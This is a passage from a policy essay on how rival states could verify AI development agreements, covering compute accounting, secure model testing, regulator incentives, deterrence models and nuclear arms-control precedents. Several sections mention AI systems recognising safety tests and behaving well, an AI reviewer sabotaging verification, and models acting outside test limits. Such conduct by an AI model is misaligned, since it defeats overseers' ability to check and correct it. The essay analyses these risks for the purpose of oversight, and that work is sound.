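| Chip inventory | Serial numbers, sales records, location signals | A list of chips, owners and places | How much computing power State A has | Suppliers, customers, size of sites | Partly; visits and records work, but states could fake remote signals |
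| Monitoring of computing use | Power readings, network traffic or chip logs | Estimated chip-hours and type of work | The project kept to its computing limit | Work patterns, and possibly code and data | Roughly, but not against a state determined to cheat |
| Re-running sampled work | Code, data and saved models for randomly chosen jobs | A match or a mismatch | The chips did the work in the log | Nearly everything, unless the facility is secure | Not between rivals, who lack a facility they both trust |
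| Repeating model tests in a secure facility | The model, the test and an agreed program | A score, or a pass or fail | What the models can do, and how well the monitor works | Little if the security holds, the whole model if it fails | For less sensitive models only |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowing | Staff, officials and a confidential channel | Testimony and leads | Any claim, including whether staff understand the work | Whatever the witness knows | Yes, with uncertain results |
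| Intelligence | Satellite images, intercepted messages, human sources | Leads and estimates | State A has no undeclared sites or projects | Anything State B can find, with no limit agreed beforehand | Yes, with uncertain results |

The checks that work today are mostly the ones that reveal least about the computing itself. An inspector can count racks, read serial numbers and install cameras to check that no chips leave, and Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. An inspector in a plutonium store can also weigh the cans, but as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

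Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. But those inspectors work for the US government, and a state would find it much harder to accept a resident auditor from another country.

Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for inspecting sites that State A has not declared. The convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so nobody knows whether a strong state would admit the inspectors.

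### Counting the chips

State B could build its chip inventory from sales records and then confirm it by visits. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks that the United States could put in place in about a year to find out where exported chips are, who is using them and whether the use is legitimate. They expect the same methods to help with future international agreements. But the methods would work best on an importer. If State A designs the chips and keeps many of them at home, its export records won't cover those.

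State B could also check a chip's general location without entering the building. Several servers in known places each send the chip a signal, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be less than 750 kilometres from the server. But if State A's engineers extracted the key, they could leave a cheap device behind to answer while they used the chip somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that remote location checks probably need more secure chips.

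### Asking the people

Whistleblowing needs no new technology. Scher uses as a model the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Reporting a secret AI project to a foreign government would be much riskier than reporting a fraud, so Scher adds that asylum might have to cover the informant's family. Interviews also have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff. Lie detectors would add little at present, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

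These checks depend on how many people know about a project. If each person who knew about an undeclared project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be about 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Automated research lets a developer do the same work with fewer staff, so fewer people could report it. Scher notes that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing, but will need only computing once models are capable enough.

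Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to help break an international agreement, as a partial substitute. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. State B would also have to confirm that State A was using the version that refuses.

### A computing account

The best check on the size of State A's project is compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, State B tests whether the register is accurate, and State A then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

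Take a site with 100,000 chips over 30 days. Each chip is available for 720 hours, which makes 72 million chip-hours.

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 72.0 million |
| Work that State B has verified | 68.0 million |
| Idle time that State B has verified | 2.5 million |
| Unexplained | 1.5 million |

If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained time is enough for:

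1.5 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fifth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, so State B could be fairly sure that nobody had completed a secret run that reached the threshold at this site during the month. But at the same rate, the unexplained total would pass 10²⁵ in the fifth month, so State B should keep a running total instead of starting again at zero each month.

An account of chip use that is accurate enough to rule out a big training run is still far too imprecise to rule out the development of a better training method. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less than about 10²¹ operations of computing, an amount that eight H100s, a common AI chip, could supply. The 2% of chip-hours that State B could not explain would cover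 about 2,000 projects of that size.

Large experiments are easier to detect, and developers need them. Scher reports that many ideas work well at small scale but fail at large scale, and some of the most important methods show their full benefit only in large runs. State A could hide the search for an idea much more easily than a large-scale test of whether it works.

### How State B would verify the entries

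Idle time is the simpler entry to check. Power readings would show whether a rack was working hard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes another method: the auditor sends a small mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with something else. This tells the auditor whether the chip is in use, but not what it is working on.

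State B would verify the 68 million chip-hours of work by repeating some of it. For a training run, the developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals. State B would pick one interval at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. The two may differ slightly even if State A is honest, because chips do not always carry out the same calculation in the same order, so State B would need to know how much difference to allow.

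If State A had falsified 1% of the intervals, State B would have to repeat about 230 of them for a 90% chance of finding at least one falsified interval. This number hardly depends on how long each interval is, so the check takes much less computing when intervals are short. If the month were divided into 10,000 equal intervals, repeating 230 of them would take about 1.6 million chip-hours, or more than 2,000 chips running for the whole month. With 100,000 intervals, it would take a little over 200 chips, but the developer would have to save and guard ten times as many copies of the model.

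Repeating the work does not show how long it originally took. State A could declare that a job had used 10 million chip-hours when an efficient version needed only 9.5 million, and spend the other half million on something else. Every repeated sample would still match. If such padding made up 5% of the verified work, it would hide 3.4 million chip-hours, more than twice the gap State B could see. To prevent this, State B would need a good estimate of how fast each job could have run, and Baker and colleagues list making that estimate among the unsolved research problems.

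### What a perfect account would miss

If State A's records accounted for every chip-hour, State B would know what ran on the declared chips, but not necessarily what it was for. Inference, which means running a finished model, looks much the same whether the model is answering customers or designing its successor.

Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between chips one of the more promising ways to tell inference from training. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Text could still pass through the slow connection, but a large training run spread over many groups would become extremely slow. This would be a sensible way to stop large runs, but it would do little about automated research, because the agents' own thinking is inference, and 128 chips are many more than the eight that were enough for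 half of the methods in Barnett's sample.

State B would have to examine the content of the work to learn its purpose. Scher proposes automatic classifiers that read the instructions given to a model and its answers, and AI reviewers that read a company's code and report only what is relevant to the agreement. State A's developer could disguise the work to fool the classifier, and an outsider would struggle to confirm that the classifier had checked every conversation. The AI reviewer could make mistakes or sabotage the verification. Even a perfect review would leave the purpose of some work unclear, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

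Scher's most useful idea for catching a secret project is to review the training code on large, monitored sites for undeclared methods. State A might discover a method on a few hidden chips, but it would want to use it on its biggest machines, where reviewers could spot it. Approved projects are also expected to produce new methods, so a new method alone would not prove that there was a secret project. State B would have to check whether the approved project's own records showed how its agents had found the method.

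Even a perfect account covers only the sites on State A's list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they paid more attention to watching known chips than to finding hidden ones. Its own analysis suggests that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones start to look like ordinary buildings.

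A hidden site with 9,000 chips, running at the speed used in the account above, could do about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. That is over four times the number left unexplained at the declared site. State B could gain more from finding this small site than from spending years improving its account of the large one.

No one has a full list of the chips either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large facilities, had located data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. An intelligence agency would do better, but anyone relying on public records could easily miss a hidden site.

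New chips are easier to track than old ones. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they use, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors recorded every chip as it left the factory, State B would only have to search for the chips State A already owned. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

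### Testing a model without seeing it

State A will not give its rival the model, and State B will not believe a score that State A reports. Lawfare describes the general solution, which is to run an agreed program on private data so that the other side sees only the result but can confirm that the right program ran on the right data. A test of State A's model might go like this:

1. Both states read the testing program and agree on what it may report, such as whether the model scored above 40%.
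2. State A calculates a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model at all, and gives the fingerprint to State B.
3. State A loads the encrypted model into a secure computer, and State B loads its encrypted questions.
4. The computer confirms that the model matches the fingerprint, runs the test, and signs a statement saying which program it ran.
5. State B receives the agreed result and the statement, and the computer erases everything else.

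State A cannot train the model to answer the questions because it never sees them, and State B never sees the model. The result is limited to a yes or no because a dishonest tester could otherwise write a program that smuggled parts of the model out in a long, apparently harmless report. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends this kind of "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep the model, the data and the test questions private.

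The same arrangement could test the safeguards. State B could choose which forbidden actions to plant, and the computer would output only the number that the monitor stopped. This would be much better than repeating tests that State A's regulator picked.

State B would still have to show that the model in the test was the one doing the research. The fingerprint helps only if secure equipment in the data centre also checks it against the model that the agents are running. Otherwise, State A could submit a weaker model and get an accurate score for the wrong model. This check also would not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

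Chinese experts have shown interest in such methods. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's data or its weights (the numbers that make up the model). This is mathematically correct, but a proof about one event does not show that nothing else happened, and proofs about large models need hardware as well as mathematics.

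### Why both sides have to trust the equipment

A computer that can read a model well enough to check it can also be used to steal it. If State B is checking State A's model, State A will worry that State B has hidden something in the computer to copy the model, while State B will worry that State A has altered the computer to produce false results. Each has good reason to object to a computer supplied by the other, and buying one from a third country may only leave both worried about tampering.

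Some recent Nvidia chips already offer "confidential computing", which encrypts a model and its data so that the computer's owner can't read them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judges that this works on a limited scale for computations of low sensitivity. It was meant for customers who rent computers from a company, and a government that holds the chip in its own laboratory is a much stronger opponent than that company. If State A extracted the key the chip uses to sign its statements, it could sign any result it liked without State B noticing.

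*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that both states verify, possibly on neutral ground. Each state would examine the building, the machines and the code before any secrets went in. Both would need to guard the site afterwards, since one unsupervised night could invalidate the inspection. The paper combines this with simple, special-purpose devices in ordinary data centres. Experts can examine these devices much more thoroughly than an AI chip.

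Examining even one chip is hard. Baker and colleagues propose publishing the design, scanning a finished chip and comparing the two, but they list doing this reliably as an unsolved problem. Other researchers want to avoid the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without any processor that both sides have to trust, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a wider design with the same aim. If this approach works, it would remove one of the worst obstacles, but State B would still have to work out from the raw record whether State A had followed the rules.

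None of the more ambitious equipment is ready. One promising device would be a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test this device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a December 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, found that the technical tools were still not ready to use. Harack and colleagues rated rules on data centre computing as impossible to verify in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

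The same survey suggests that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a shutdown as the last resort when monitoring leaves doubts. A shutdown would work because chips can't run without power. But State A wants to run its approved project, so State B would have to accept weaker evidence or wait for better equipment.

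### What rivals could work on together

State A and State B would have more reason to trust equipment they had developed together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of safety research by the risk that cooperation could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help one rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm.

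| Area | Judgement | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Better suited | Hidden flaws in shared tools, and exposure of hardware details |
| Protocols and good practice | Better suited | States may bend standards to suit their own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | More difficult | A partner could misuse the computers or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | More difficult | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability can also improve a rival's models |

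Verification suits cooperation between the two states because it mostly confirms what one side has already stated. A tool that measures how much computing power a training run used doesn't reveal how to train a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew beforehand how much the other could see. The two states could also agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to protect a model's weights, without revealing their own companies' practices.

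A serious danger of joint work on verification is that a partner could build a secret weakness into the tools and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This is a good safeguard for software, whose published code anyone can read, but it helps less with hardware, because a published design does not prove that a factory followed it.

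Some Americans want preparations to begin before there is a treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. The next month, IFP recommended that the government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

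Evaluations are the difficult case, because State B most wants to know what State A's models can do. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation on evaluations, and they see less risk in working together on how to test monitoring systems than in testing the models directly. The two states could have a publicly available model attempt sabotage and compare how well each side's monitor caught it, so neither would have to give the other access to its own agents.

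## When a rival would accept another state's approval

State A's regulator belongs to a government that may badly want the project to succeed. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two months later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official who received an American approval after those remarks could fairly ask whether the regulator had been free to refuse.

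American officials distrust China in much the same way. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that three US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless.

Even if each government thinks the other's experts are competent, it has reason to distrust their approval if it suspects they would approve a bad project when their own side stood to gain from it.

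### How favouritism empties an approval

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this suspicion matters. The chance that an approved project breaks the rules is:

bad projects approved ÷ (bad projects approved + sound projects approved)

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 proposed projects break the rules, so State B starts by assuming that any one project has a 10% chance of being bad. The regulator approves 855 (95%) of the 900 sound projects. The table compares a strict regulator, which approves 10% of the bad projects, with a lenient one, which approves 90%.

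| Who has checked | Bad projects that pass | Sound projects that pass | Chance that a project that passed is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A strict regulator | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| A lenient regulator | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| A lenient regulator, then an outside check that catches 80% of bad projects | 18 | 855 | 2.1% |

If the strict regulator approves the project, State B can lower its estimate of the chance that the project is bad from 10% to about 1%. State B learns almost nothing from the lenient regulator's approval, because that regulator approves bad projects nearly as often as sound ones. The lenient regulator might have better laboratories and more skilled staff, but this doesn't help State B if the regulator approves the project regardless of what they find.

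State B will rarely know which kind of regulator it is dealing with. If it thinks the two kinds are equally likely, an approved project has a 5.5% chance of being bad, which is about halfway between 1.2% and 9.5%.

The last row assumes that the outside check passes every sound project and that its mistakes are independent of the regulator's. The second assumption could easily be false. Suppose the strict regulator let its ten bad projects through because the models recognised the safety test and behaved well. A different kind of check that caught 80% of them would leave two bad projects among 857, or 0.2%. If State B repeated the regulator's test, the models would recognise it again, all ten would pass, and the figure would stay at 1.2%, even though State B would be more confident in the result.

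Two governments could share a flaw like this without noticing, for example if they used the same public benchmark or the same company's model to review the agents' transcripts. Conitzer worries about officials who approve each step because of an AI system's argument that the step is safe. A judge may already hesitate to overrule an opaque program that labels a defendant "high-risk", and an official would find it even harder to overrule a superhuman system's argument about its successor. If officials in both states deferred to similar systems, the second state's approval would add little assurance to the first's.

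State B can use the same numbers to estimate roughly when a check is worth its cost. An 80% check finds a bad project in about one of every 13 approvals from the lenient regulator and one of every 108 from the strict one. If finding a bad project lets State B avoid the harm, a check is worthwhile when the harm would cost more than about 13 times as much as the check for the lenient regulator's approvals, or about 108 times as much for the strict regulator's. A routine project may well not justify the expense, but a project that could lead to a catastrophe does, even if the strict regulator approved it.

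### When the threat of discovery is enough

So far the number of bad projects has been fixed, but State A can decide whether to cheat, and a good enough check may put it off. Let G be what State A would gain by cheating undetected, and d the chance that State B detects it. If State B does detect it, State A loses the gain and also suffers a penalty P. On average, cheating brings State A:

(1 − d)G − dP

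This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when:

d > G/(G + P)

If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 40, a 20% chance of detection is enough. If both are 10, State B needs a chance of more than 50%.

This calculation fails when the gain is a decisive lead over every rival. If that gain is 990 and the penalty is still 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 99%, and no method State B could use today comes close. The penalty would probably shrink as well, since a state with such a lead might be able to ignore sanctions.

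Late detection can also make deterrence fail. If State B finds out only after the new model is finished, State A suffers the penalty but keeps the gain. State A is then deterred only if d > G/P, where d is the probability of detection, G is the gain and P is the penalty. When the gain is as large as the penalty, even certain detection does not deter State A.

Faster research makes late detection more likely. Suppose State B has a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project takes a year, the chance of discovery is 72%, which is enough to deter State A if the gain and the penalty are equal. If AI agents did the same work in three months, the chance would be only 27%. State B would have to roughly double its monthly chance of detection, to about 21%, to get back above the 50% needed for deterrence.

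The condition also assumes that detection leads to a penalty. But State B may learn of the project from a spy and be unable to publish the evidence, and State A will deny everything. Some penalties are also already in use. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department moved in November to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. The United States can't threaten China with restrictions it has already imposed, although it could offer to lift them.

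### Two states deciding whether to start

Conitzer's game, from November 2026, leaves out inspectors and penalties. Each of the two parties chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1. Each project also causes expected damage r, which both parties suffer equally. The table gives one party's results for several values of r.

| Assumption | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
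|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| Risks do not add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

At r = 1/4, both parties should start, and both benefit. At r = 3/2, if the risks are additive, neither should start even if the other does, because a project harms its owner more than it helps. At r = 3/4, the parties face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started.

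The Prisoner's Dilemma also shows that national approvals can be a problem even without favouritism. If only State A starts, it gains 1/4 and State B loses 3/4. An honest regulator in State A, required by law to weigh the costs and benefits for its own country, would approve the project. In this model, the same happens whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. State B could therefore have good reason to object even if it accepted all of the regulator's findings.

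The last row covers risks that do not grow with the number of projects. Self-improvement may always end in disaster, whoever begins it, or it may never do so, and nobody knows which. In that case, a second project adds no danger. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. The outcome is stable if both light candles or if neither does. Conitzer suggests that people could reach the bad outcome out of habit, because they had always lit small candles and did not stop when only large ones were on sale.

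In the duplex case, State B's decision depends on how sure it is that State A is holding back. If State B starts, it gets −1/2 whatever State A does. If it holds back, it gets 0 when State A also holds back and −3/2 when State A goes ahead. Holding back is therefore better if State B is more than two-thirds sure that State A is doing the same. For any r above 1, the required confidence is 1/r, so at r = 10 State B needs to be just over 10% sure. A greater danger requires less assurance because the benefit of joining a race becomes smaller relative to the damage.

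This result is encouraging for an agreement not to start, but less helpful for an approval. By approving a project, State A in effect claims that r is small. If State B believes the claim and could use similar methods and safeguards, its best choice in the model is to start its own project, which State A may not want.

Nobody knows r, and the right model is probably somewhere between the two extremes, as Conitzer says. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. One person refused to take part because they thought no reasonable list was possible. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from fixing weaknesses in computer security to understanding in depth how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks they disagreed so widely because they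 were imagining different outcomes. If even people with similar worries disagreed this much at a friendly event, State A and State B can hardly expect to agree on r.

### How nuclear rivals checked each other

Washington and Moscow had a similar problem for half a century, and neither solved it by accepting the other's approvals. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, they could not agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, "the very category that required intrusive verification", as War on the Rocks puts it. The first limits on missiles, in 1972, covered what each side could count by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

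On-site inspection came later. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The START treaty of 1991 added many more kinds of visit. Rivals can therefore accept each other's resident inspectors, although these inspectors counted missiles and did not read anyone's research.

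New START, which took effect in February 2011, was the last treaty of this kind. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, it required the two countries to exchange data on their weapons, notify each other of changes, and exhibit new types of missile. They also had to not interfere with each other's satellites, and to send officials to a joint commission at least twice a year to deal with complaints. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

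At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile and counted its warheads, while covers hid the design. The IAEA uses the same mix of declarations and random checks. The negotiators even specified what the inspectors could bring, including flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

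The system depended on both governments wanting it to continue. They agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and extended the treaty by five years in February 2021. In 2022 the United States tried to restart inspections, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The inspectors did not cause the breakdown, and better equipment would not have prevented it.

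Satellites could still show bases and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit on deployed warheads by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspectors at the bases might have enabled the United States to determine whether it had.

In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Russian parliament six days later that Russia was still observing the limits. His statement is a purely national finding, which may well be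 true but which American inspectors have no right to check.

The nuclear record is good evidence that enemies can exchange accurate information even while they aim thousands of missiles at each other. It is weaker evidence for AI, because missiles are hard to copy and take years to develop. Eighteen visits a year were enough for an arsenal that changed slowly, but an AI project could change completely between visits.

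### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. Lim and Kok report that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it when they met in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it then. Both governments announced it in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. They describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it, while the Chinese text uses the ordinary term.

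The incident channel could be useful in a crisis. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. They do share some. The German Marshall Fund lists incidents in which models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests. But earlier hotlines have not always worked. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

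By mid-November neither the United States nor China had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release, but that China's summary did not mention them.

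Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's account of the meeting described no specific mechanism. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but neither country has announced a way to check whether the other complies.

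*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has signatures from leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, and from the president of the European Commission. The signatories want independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Neither the United States nor China, the two countries whose projects most need checking, signed.

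Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and the public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. The British AI Security Institute is to publish standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Britain has also offered other countries the institute's expertise.

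| Initiative | Who supports it | What it shares or would share | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Both governments | Views on risks and benefits | No findings or approvals |
| US-China incident channel | Both governments | Warnings about serious incidents | No findings or approvals |
| September leaders' call | 20 countries and the European Commission president | Incident reports, common standards and access to trusted evaluation | Nothing yet |
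| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Developers' disclosures, incident reports and independent checks | No rule on approvals |

Britain's offer of expertise is the closest of these to reliance, because a country without its own testers might simply adopt the institute's results. A rival with its own testers would probably prefer to read the standards and run the tests itself. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Britain is asking for international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law. It therefore has no national approvals for other states to recognise at present.

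The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends a more modest arrangement in which the United States and China share selected information about new threats and how to test for them, such as whether a model can design novel pathogens or evade control. Each country would then work on safety in parallel. State B would hardly need to trust State A, because it could try out a testing method on its own models. This would help State B's evaluators improve, but it wouldn't give them any evidence about State A's project.

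### The case for relying on State A's regulator

One argument for relying on national regulators is speed. A regulator inside the developer's offices can examine a change to the agents' permissions the day someone proposes it. An international panel might need weeks to assemble, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time the panel reported. Slow review could also be dangerous, because safety measures might have to wait for approval along with other changes.

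Secrecy is an even stronger argument for relying on national regulators' findings, as it was for certifying regulators. American agencies that accuse Chinese firms of copying American models using only the models' output will not want Chinese reviewers to see how those models are trained.

The national regulator also has an advantage in expertise, because people who understand the most advanced systems are scarce and live in very few countries. An international body would have to recruit many of them from the companies and governments it was supposed to check. A national regulator can follow one project from beginning to end and notice when an engineer's explanation changes.

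Sovereignty is another argument for relying on national approvals. The American government has said it opposes global regulation, so it might sign only an arrangement that left approvals to national regulators. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a respectable precedent for a limited agreement. It left out the tests that were hardest to verify but largely ended American and Soviet explosions in the atmosphere.

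The arguments from speed, secrecy, expertise and sovereignty show that State A's regulator should do most of the reviewing, but they give State B much less reason to believe its findings. A regulator could be just as fast, expert and good at keeping secrets while approving 90% of bad projects, and State A's sovereignty would prevent State B from making it change. State B needs a way to use the regulator's access without having to trust a body loyal to State A.

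### The case for direct international review

If State A's project went wrong, State B would bear part of the damage, and so would countries with no AI industry. In Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma, State A's project harms State B three times as much as it helps State A. It seems unreasonable to let State A alone judge whether that risk is worth taking, even if its regulator is honest.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. Amodo likewise presents technical verification as a way for the two countries to pace AI development without naive trust. On this view, a regulator's good reputation is a poor substitute for evidence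 that State B can examine itself.

A shared body could also give smaller countries a say. Most of the countries behind the September call could never send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre on their own, and neither superpower has much reason to invite them. A shared body could at least let them ask questions and hear the answers.

Scher and colleagues, however, propose a halt, whereas a reviewer of State A's approved project would expect to find plenty of training. The reviewer would have to judge whether that training was safe, using the same imperfect tests as the regulator. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute told the British prime minister that it is "highly uncertain" how far AI's role in building AI will go. Moving the decision to an international body would not remove that uncertainty.

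Direct review also depends on State A's continued permission. New START had detailed rules and years of successful inspections, and Russia still suspended it over a war in another country. An international reviewer therefore cannot be State B's only protection. But State B would notice if the inspectors had to leave, whereas a captured regulator could keep issuing approvals without State B noticing the change.

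### Conditions for acceptance

The calculations and the nuclear record suggest six conditions that State A's approval would have to meet.

1. State A's regulator has refused or stopped projects that its own government wanted. Without such cases, State B can't tell a strict regulator from a lenient one.
2. State B has at least one check that it controls and that would fail for different reasons from the regulator's. European regulators regained this kind of independence only after the 737 MAX crashes.
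3. State B would discover cheating early enough to deprive State A of the gain. The agreement should treat a refusal of access as a breach, so that State A cannot win time by arguing with inspectors.
4. State A would lose something it values, and both governments have settled in advance what that is.
5. State B makes its own decision about the risk, because even an honest regulator in State A may ignore harm abroad.
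6. State B opens comparable projects of its own. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections through ABACC partly because each could inspect the other.

Shih and colleagues add a practical requirement to turn general aims into concrete claims that someone can check. State B could test the claim "No successor model runs until two named officials have signed," for example, but "Humans remain in control" is too vague for an inspector.

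The US-China dialogue comes closest to meeting the sixth condition, since it treats the two governments as equals, but it gives neither of them access to anything. It does not address the other conditions. This is not surprising for talks that are only a few months old, but it means that an approval either government sent the other today would have very little to support it.

### A low-risk project

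Suppose a developer in State A wants AI agents to rewrite the software that runs an existing model so that the model uses less electricity. A person reviews every change, the agents cannot alter the test that measures the savings, and the project does not train a new model. A mistake might waste money or cause an outage, but State B would have time to react.

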